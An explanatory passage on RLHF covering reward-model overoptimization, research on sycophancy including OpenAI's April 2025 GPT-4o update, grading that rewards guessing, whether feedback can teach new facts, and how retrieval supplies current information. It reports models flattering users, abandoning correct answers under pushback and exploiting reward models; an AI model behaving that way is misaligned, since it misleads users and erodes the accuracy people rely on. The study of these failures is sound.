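If a is 1 and b is 0.2 in the first formula (invented values), the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. The researchers fitted the formula to data with N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N = 60,000.

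Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If a score is the sum of real quality and noise, and both vary equally, picking high-scoring answers gains half a point of quality for each point of score, so quality still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must be wrong in a more systematic way, perhaps because training leads to answers unlike any in the comparisons.

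Overoptimization still occurs when the reward model is dropped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

More recent work asks how much improvement a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit for a simplified model of the problem:

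gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. More data raises the limit slowly. With p at 1, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises it by only about 21%.

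They tested the pattern with a gold model with 70 billion weights, newer reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so the results are a better guide to the shape of the problem than to where it would begin in a commercial system.

Scores are known to go wrong by favouring longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length and found that it explained some of the advantage of early RLHF summaries. In the experiments with DPO-type methods, penalizing length during training changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it didn't cure over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models exploited length more than larger ones. Replacing human raters with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*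 (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, notes that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### Sycophancy: what raters reward

If people like to hear that they are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly, and the policy will learn to agree. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

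Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised the same argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In one test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4, which had correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

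All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, but that alone doesn't prove the feedback was the cause. The researchers therefore looked at 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer people chose. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreeing with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

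Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. As they optimised answers against it, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a variant by adding to the reward model's context a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Picking the best of N answers with this variant gave more truthful results than picking with the original. So the reward model could detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores showed. Both people and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake.

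One weakness of this analysis is that it doesn't distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), made this distinction by using an AI grader to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

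| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

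Agreement has a modest advantage in the first two datasets and almost none in the third. Much of the advantage occurs where the user's claim is valid. For false claims about moral or personal matters, though, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. Preferences seem to depend a great deal on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

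A modest bias in the comparisons can have a large effect on the policy, by the same arithmetic that turned a 55–45 preference into an 88–12 split. It is harder to show that this happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most earlier evidence as observational, because it rarely separates the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation. The paper proposes a constraint that stops post-training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one that unconstrained training would have produced.

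### Where in training sycophancy appears

Yao and colleagues found that a model fresh from pretraining shows one kind of sycophancy but not another, which suggests that human feedback is not the only source of sycophancy.

In their first test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured its "push", which is how much it reduced the log-probability lead of the model's own answer over the claimed one. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, the lead is log 8, or about 2.1, so the claim needs a push of at least 2.1 to change the answer to B. The pretrained models already responded to such claims, and a professor's claim moved them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking, but it also increased the leads, so the models changed their answers less often even when the push was just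 as large.

In the second test, the user objected to the model's answer with the same "Are you sure?" message that Sharma and colleagues had used. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, whereas every post-trained version changed correct answers more often than its pretrained original. On the questions where their confidence was lowest, the released models changed more than half of their correct answers. Most of them changed answers even more often if the user named another option, and some then changed almost every answer, regardless of their initial confidence.

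Giving in to objections therefore seems to come from post-training, but not specifically from RLHF. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in the most, and DPO reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at each stage. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain many polite apologies, which the models would learn to imitate. The study used small models that answered with a single letter, so its results may not apply to large models that reason before they answer.

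### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Within days it was clear that the update had made the model far too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of what went wrong.

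ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

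The thumbs data differ from the comparisons in standard RLHF in ways that would make flattery more likely. Paid raters usually follow written instructions and compare two answers to someone else's question, while ChatGPT users choose whether to rate a single answer about their own plans or poem. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the InstructGPT project but had left OpenAI by then, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said that nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

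OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the same problem. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data. In effect, a preference for agreeable answers had influenced both the training and the user trial that was supposed to catch the training's mistakes.

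Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which is part of the model's context, and this reduced the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model's weights, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to stop a launch, to test for them specifically, and to give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with the numbers.

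### Sycophancy in newer models

These efforts haven't eliminated sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured how models respond to people weighing a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the person's view than against it and, on average, agreed with and flattered participants. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who expected commercial pressure to make it worse, but a poor result after two years of attention to the problem.

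Some of the remaining sycophancy comes from the context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user, like the notes some chatbots keep. Placing the profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long analytical text without personal content slightly reduced such agreement. A developer who improves the human comparisons could still make the product more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

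An AI judge used in place of human raters can make a model more sycophantic, depending on the values it emphasises. In the same study, the researchers searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised these values, and with judges that played them down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. Because the researchers had deliberately picked the worst values, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions, the experiment shows that a judge's values can increase sycophancy, but not how often they do. The result is consistent with a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in April 2026, that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

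Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting judgements from more representative groups of people. They also suggest checking the comparisons for cases where the user is wrong, and reweighting those cases before training so that the data don't reward agreement with the user's mistakes.

### Guessing or admitting ignorance

A model that lacks information about who won an election can guess or answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading answers favours guessing. Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that "I don't know" is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)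 lists eight widely cited tests that are graded this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Whether a model should guess depends on how its answers are graded. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.75. If "I don't know" instead earns 0.3 points and wrong answers lose nothing, guessing is better only when q is above 0.3.

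The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which normally uses the same grading. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested partial credit in this kind of training. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The researchers had to tune the reward because it controls the balance between answering and declining.

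In RLHF, raters compare answers instead of marking them right or wrong, so an admission of ignorance can win, depending on what the raters know and value. Suppose Holm won, and raters compare "Rivera won" with "I have no information about that". Raters who look up the result will prefer the second answer, while those who don't may well prefer the first because it answers the question. If 30% look it up and the rest all prefer the first answer, the reward model learns to score the false answer 0.85 higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states more generally that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

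Raters can also make a model more cautious. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility, and the model ended up hedging even on a simple question about a pumpkin. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. With that instruction, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give a truthful but uninformative answer instead of a confident falsehood.

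Neither result shows that a model declines at the right times. Training it to do so requires rewarding it both for answering questions it can answer correctly and for declining those it can't. Anthropic measured slightly more wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 than from Sonnet 5, which suggests that current models still don't reliably decline when they should.

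## Whether human feedback can teach a model new facts

Training can make a model's factual answers more accurate without adding any facts to its weights. A model may recall a fact from pretraining only one time in ten, and further training can raise that to nine in ten. Training can also make the model say it doesn't know where it used to guess, which removes wrong answers without adding correct ones. A model would need a fact that was absent from its earlier training data to name the winner of yesterday's election from its weights alone.

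The argument that RLHF does not supply such facts rests on three premises:

1. RLHF multiplies the probabilities that answers already have, so an answer that starts near zero stays near zero.
2. The true answer to a question about an event after the knowledge cutoff starts near zero.
3. Human comparisons carry too little information to make up for this, and none about the event unless the rater knows what happened.

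If all three premises hold, RLHF can change how a model responds to a question about the election but can't supply the winner's name. But each premise has exceptions.

### What the best policy does with an unlikely answer

The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

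At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so r(x, y) − β × log(π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π* gives the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for both human preferences and checkable rewards, because the two differ only in where r comes from.

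In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compare the formula to Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief on evidence. The starting model's probabilities are the prior belief and e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, so an answer with a tiny prior needs extremely strong evidence to become likely.

Suppose that Rivera was the clear favourite when the training data ended, but that the winner was Okafor, a candidate who joined the race later. Raters look up the result, and they like "Okafor won" and "I cannot know this" equally well. With β at 0.5 and invented numbers for the rest, the formula gives:

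| Answer | Old probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Old probability × e^(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rivera won" | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 26% |
| "I cannot know this" | 0.05 | 2 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 74% |
| "Okafor won" | 0.000001 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.0000546 | 0.0015% |

The model's answers about the election have become much more honest. The probability that it names Okafor has also risen about fifteenfold, but only to about one in 67,000.

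### When a fact can get in

The result depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, however unlikely that answer was before. A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. Suppose raters somewhat prefer the winner's name to an admission of ignorance, so that "Okafor won" has a reward of 3. With β at 0.5, that answer's probability after training is still only about one in 10,000. At 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it is 31%, and at 0.05 it is above 99.9%.

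So the formula alone doesn't rule out learning the name. The greater obstacle is that training has to find this optimum by sampling. Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy generates. If the policy generates 100 answers to this question, the chance that "Okafor won" appears even once is about one in 10,000.

Raters who know a fact can, however, teach it to a model in the ordinary sense of the word if the true answer is already a likely guess. In the original version of the example, the model gave Rivera a probability of 0.6 and Holm 0.3, and Holm won. If the remaining 0.1 goes to admissions of ignorance and the rewards are again 0 for the false answer and 2 for the other two, the best policy names Holm 73% of the time. The same could work for whether a central bank raised interest rates or which of two finalists won a match, but much of the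 news can't be narrowed to a few likely answers in advance.

A fact can also come from text that the model being trained did not write. If a developer trained Flan-T5-XXL with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the PRISM comparison about South Africa's president, the training data would include the name Cyril Ramaphosa, which came from GPT-4's weights. Even then, the model might not learn the name, because making its own answer, "Jacob Zuma", less probable would also reduce the DPO loss. The reward model is another possible source. If the developer builds it from a newer language model, it may score a true answer highly without help from raters, but the policy still has to produce that answer first.

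### How much a comparison can convey

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a choice among N fixed candidates carries at most log₂ N bits about whatever guided the choice, so a comparison of two answers carries at most one bit. Mistakes reduce this amount. If a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, the choice carries only about 0.16 bits about which answer is better.

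Human rankings carry little information compared with pretraining text. To train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, the rankings together would have carried at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, while the text used to pretrain a large model runs to terabytes.

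Reinforcement learning also conveys information slowly. In pretraining, every token provides a signal, but in reinforcement learning a single reward may follow an answer of many thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library used in post-training, gives a figure of roughly one bit of information per episode, meaning one attempt and its reward. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* contrasts a terabit of weights with a gigabit or a megabit of post-training data. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on a personal website, describes it as puzzling that the method works so well with so little information. This is less puzzling if reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do, because selecting takes few bits.

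A few bits can still have a large effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The limit also doesn't rule out teaching one name. Picking a name from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, so in principle 20 well-chosen comparisons by infallible raters would be enough. In RLHF, however, raters compare whole answers, and if neither answer names Okafor, their choice can't point to him.

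Feedback in words could state the fact itself, as in "No, Okafor won." *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes learning a reward model from such feedback as difficult, partly because people express themselves imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

Raters can only pass on what they know or look up. The AI newsletter Interconnects described the work in 2023 from its author's own experience. Raters read two coherent answers of several paragraphs each and picked one, usually on style. Developers had them check facts for only part of the data, if any, and raters judged by gut feeling whether the date of an event was right. It concluded that RLHF didn't correct subtle factual errors. This is one practitioner's account, without figures, and developers may well check more today. But a rater who hasn't heard of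 Okafor could easily mistake the true answer for an invention and mark it down.

### Writing the fact into the example answers

Supervised fine-tuning avoids both the sampling problem and the one-bit limit, because the example answer states the fact in full. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined how training on new facts this way affects a model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and short questions based on the public database Wikidata, such as where a place called Benedict is located (Hubbard County).

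To find out what the model knew, the researchers collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered every training question correctly. So fine-tuning can add facts to the weights, at least in the sense that the model correctly answers the questions it trained on.

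But this damaged the model's use of its older knowledge. These are the results for a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts, tested on other questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Facts the model reliably knew before fine-tuning | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Facts the model did not know before | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Errors also increased on kinds of questions that were absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown locations could increase errors about who founded a company. Removing the unknown facts or stopping training early prevented most of the decline, but both measures work by not teaching the model the new facts.

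The experiment used one model and very short answers, and it tested supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. Gekhman and colleagues think the findings may also matter for DPO, but they didn't test this. Later work supports part of the result. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends it to long answers and reports that models trained on verified reference text were less factual than models trained on model-generated text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model fine-tuned on Okafor's victory might therefore name Okafor as the winner of other elections.

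### What post-training changes inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model for changes in stored facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave a model pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They recorded the model's internal values for the true statement, then copied them, one position at a time, into its processing of the false one. If copying the values at a position pushed the answer towards "true", they inferred that the position helped to hold or retrieve the fact.

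Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map for each version. Llama's maps before and after post-training were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and just under 1. This also held for facts taken from the fine-tuning data.

Du and colleagues then copied values between the pretrained and post-trained versions of the model. Values from the pretrained version almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts usable and developed new ones.

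The test needs statements that both versions can judge correctly, so it shows that post-training left existing knowledge largely in place but doesn't rule out that it could have added new facts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the released models had gone through several kinds of post-training.

### Better recall of facts already stored

The clearest recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards rather than from RLHF. These rewards are more likely than human preferences to teach a model new facts, because they depend on whether an answer is true instead of on a rater's taste.

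Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models to answer short factual questions directly, without reasoning first. Another model compared each answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question, so no model could have picked up the tested answers during training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy changed as follows:

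| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 34.1% |

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the model before training. Among questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times in the sample, and about 84% of those where it appeared at least 65 times.

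After training, the models did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the untrained models almost caught up. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved probability towards facts the models already held and did not add new ones. A correct answer among 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model had stored it, since the model could have guessed it if the question had few plausible answers. But a model that had to guess would be unlikely to improve so much on questions it never trained on.

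Training even corrected 6% to 13% of the questions where the right answer hadn't appeared once in 128 attempts. Such an answer can still be likely enough for training to use, since one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt would be absent from all 128 attempts 88% of the time. Similar questions were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and reinforcement learning could then make them more likely.

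The gains did not extend to SimpleQA, a test of harder and more obscure facts. The models scored about 4% to 5% before and after training, whichever method the researchers used. One possible explanation is that they produce the right answer too rarely for training to reward it. A question about yesterday's election would be even harder.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a model that reasons before answering. Reasoning can help such a model recall facts. For example, listing Australia's large cities and considering purpose-built capitals may help it recall that Canberra is the capital. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on other trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but on SimpleQA only from 3.5% to 4.1%. In many cases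 the trained model reached the right answer sooner, but its reasoning wasn't visibly better.

Developers can also use preference training to improve factual accuracy if they base the preferences on something other than a rater's impression. *Finetuning Language Models for Factuality* ranked a model's answers automatically, either by checking them against an external source or by using the model's own confidence, and then applied DPO. On topics held out from training, a larger share of Llama 2's claims was correct after this training than after RLHF. The ranking by confidence used no external source, so it can't have brought in facts from outside the model.

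These results fit the view that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put in. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* discusses a strong form of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which post-training mainly teaches style and so needs few examples. It cautions that a few thousand examples can improve scores on some chat tests without helping on harder tasks. Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed more than style. Fine-tuning on facts the model knew only unreliably gave better overall accuracy (43.6%) than fine-tuning on facts it knew well (40.5%).

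### Learning to say "I don't know"

Human feedback can teach a model to admit ignorance much more easily than it can teach the model recent news. A rater only has to know that an election took place after the model's cutoff to prefer "I cannot know this" to "Rivera won". The same answer suits every other question about later events, so comparisons about one election can help with the next. Each winner's name would need its own comparisons.

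Gekhman and colleagues used example answers to teach a model to decline questions. Half the facts in their training set were unknown to the model, and they replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. With longer training, its accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the first model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

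Declining to answer some questions reduced right answers from 43% to about 36% of all test questions, but it also reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. This trade-off should be more favourable for events after the cutoff, because a model has few right answers about them to lose.

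## How retrieval puts current information in front of a model

Before a model can use a report of Holm's victory, software has to find the report and add it to the context. Generating an answer from a question and retrieved documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term for their own system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

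### Averaging over documents

Lewis and colleagues combined BART, a language model with 400 million weights, with a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. They cut the articles into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question, the system looked up the best-matching passages (five or ten during training), added each one to the question separately, and had BART calculate the probability of an answer for each passage. It then took a weighted average of these probabilities:

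p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and y is the answer. The retriever, which searches for passages, supplies p(z|x), the weight of each passage. BART supplies p(y|x, z), the probability of the answer when the context contains the question and that passage. The system sums over only the few passages with the largest weights, though in principle the sum runs over all 21 million.

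Suppose a search on the election question finds two documents. One is a report from election night, with a weight of 0.8. The other is an article from the spring about Rivera's lead in the polls, with a weight of 0.2. The model gives "Holm won" a probability of 0.9 when its context contains the report and 0.1 when it contains the poll article. The total is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Now suppose the language model and the two documents stay the same, but the retriever ranks the old article first, so the weights are swapped. The probability of "Holm won" falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Without any documents, the model gave it a probability of 0.27, so a badly ranked search leaves the user no better off than no search.

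The weights p(z|x) come from comparing vectors, which are long lists of numbers. One small language model, the document encoder, turns each passage into a vector d(z), and another, the query encoder, turns the question into a vector q(x). Training adjusts the encoders so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and its weight is proportional to e raised to that score. If one passage scores 1.39 higher than another, its weight is about four times as large, as with 0.8 and 0.2.

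Lewis and colleagues also built a version that recalculates the average at each token, so that one answer can combine several passages. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, it hardly mattered which passage was in the context, because BART could complete the titles from its own weights. Both retrieved text and stored knowledge contribute to an answer. On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

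### A retriever can be trained too

Retrieval systems can also be trained. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and BART together on pairs of questions and correct answers, using −log p(y|x) as the loss. They kept the document encoder fixed because changing it would have required recomputing the vectors of all 21 million passages.

Nobody had to mark the right passage for each question during this training. In the election example, the election-night report contributes 0.72 of the total 0.74, or 97%, although its weight is only 80%. If "Holm won" is the correct answer, training raises the report's score in proportion to that 17-point difference and lowers the poll article's score by the same amount. The query encoder gradually learns to favour passages that make correct answers likely. This is supervised learning from example answers and doesn't use human preferences.

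Training the query encoder raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 41.2% to 44.0% in one comparison, but most of the benefit came from having documents. On the test questions, the full system got 44.5% right, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion weights that answered without retrieving documents.

Lewis and colleagues then tested whether they could update the system without further training. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They ran the same trained system with a Wikipedia copy from each date:

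| Wikipedia copy | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were identical in both rows, so the change of documents accounts for the whole difference. Replacing the documents moved the system's answers forward by two years but did not make it more accurate overall. It still got about three in ten questions wrong with the right copy of the documents.

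### From a question to a cited answer

Most chatbots now put several documents into one context instead of running the model once for each. For the election question, a typical system works as follows:

1. **Index.** Before anyone asks, software collects web pages, splits them into passages and stores them in a form that it can search quickly.
2. **Query.** The language model, or a smaller program, turns the user's question into search terms. "Yesterday" is of little use as a search term, so the system needs today's date to work out which election the user means.
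3. **Ranking.** The search software orders the passages by how well they match the query, and often also by date or by the reputation of the site.
4. **Insertion.** The software copies the top passages into the context, usually with their titles, dates and addresses.
5. **Answer.** The model generates an answer and attaches links to the passages that it presents as sources.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) groups the steps of retrieval-augmented generation into retrieval, generation and knowledge integration, which combines the retrieved text with what the model has already learned.

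The best method for ranking passages depends on the question. Lewis and colleagues compared their vectors with BM25, an older formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. Vectors did much better on Natural Questions (44.0% against 31.8%), where a question and its answer may use different words. BM25 did slightly better at checking factual claims (75.1% against 74.5%), perhaps because those claims centre on names. News questions also contain many names. Many search systems combine the two methods.

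With k passages in one context, the model produces p(y|x, z₁, …, zₖ) directly, without an explicit average. This lets it compare passages, which BART couldn't do in the original design because it received only one at a time. A model given both the May poll and the election-night report can use their dates to work out that the report is newer, though it may still get this wrong. Ranking remains important because only the highest-ranked passages reach the model. If ten articles about Rivera's lead in the polls fill the available places, the model has no election-night report to compare them with.

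### How current the documents are

Whether a RAG system can name the winner also depends on the age of its documents. People use the term RAG for three common arrangements.

A fixed document store is a collection that nobody updates, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia or a set of product manuals. It goes out of date just as a model's weights do, so a chatbot that uses one may have no information about yesterday's election. A regularly refreshed index receives new documents on a schedule. If the refresh runs every night, this morning's answer can include Holm's victory but not a recount that began an hour ago.

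Live search looks for documents on the web or in a news feed when a user asks a question. Web search engines work from an index that programs called crawlers keep updating, and some chatbots then open the pages in the results to get the latest version. "Live" describes when the search takes place and doesn't guarantee that it finds the newest report, or that the newest report is correct.

### Deciding whether to search

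A chatbot that can search the web doesn't do so for every question, because searching takes time and costs money, and some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, don't need it. The language model may start a search by generating a search request instead of an answer, or a separate program called a router may determine whether a search is needed before the model starts. Some products let the user choose with a search button.

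When a product doesn't search, the model answers from its weights. In the election example, it then gives "Holm won" a probability of 0.27, compared with 0.74 after a good search. If the product searches for 90% of such questions, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.69.

In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired called this expected behaviour because the model's knowledge cutoff was in September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model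 in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

The comparison isn't a strict test, because many more reports were available by then. Still, CJR is right that the cutoff explains why the weights held no information about the raid, but not why a product that OpenAI advertises as able to search answered without that information.

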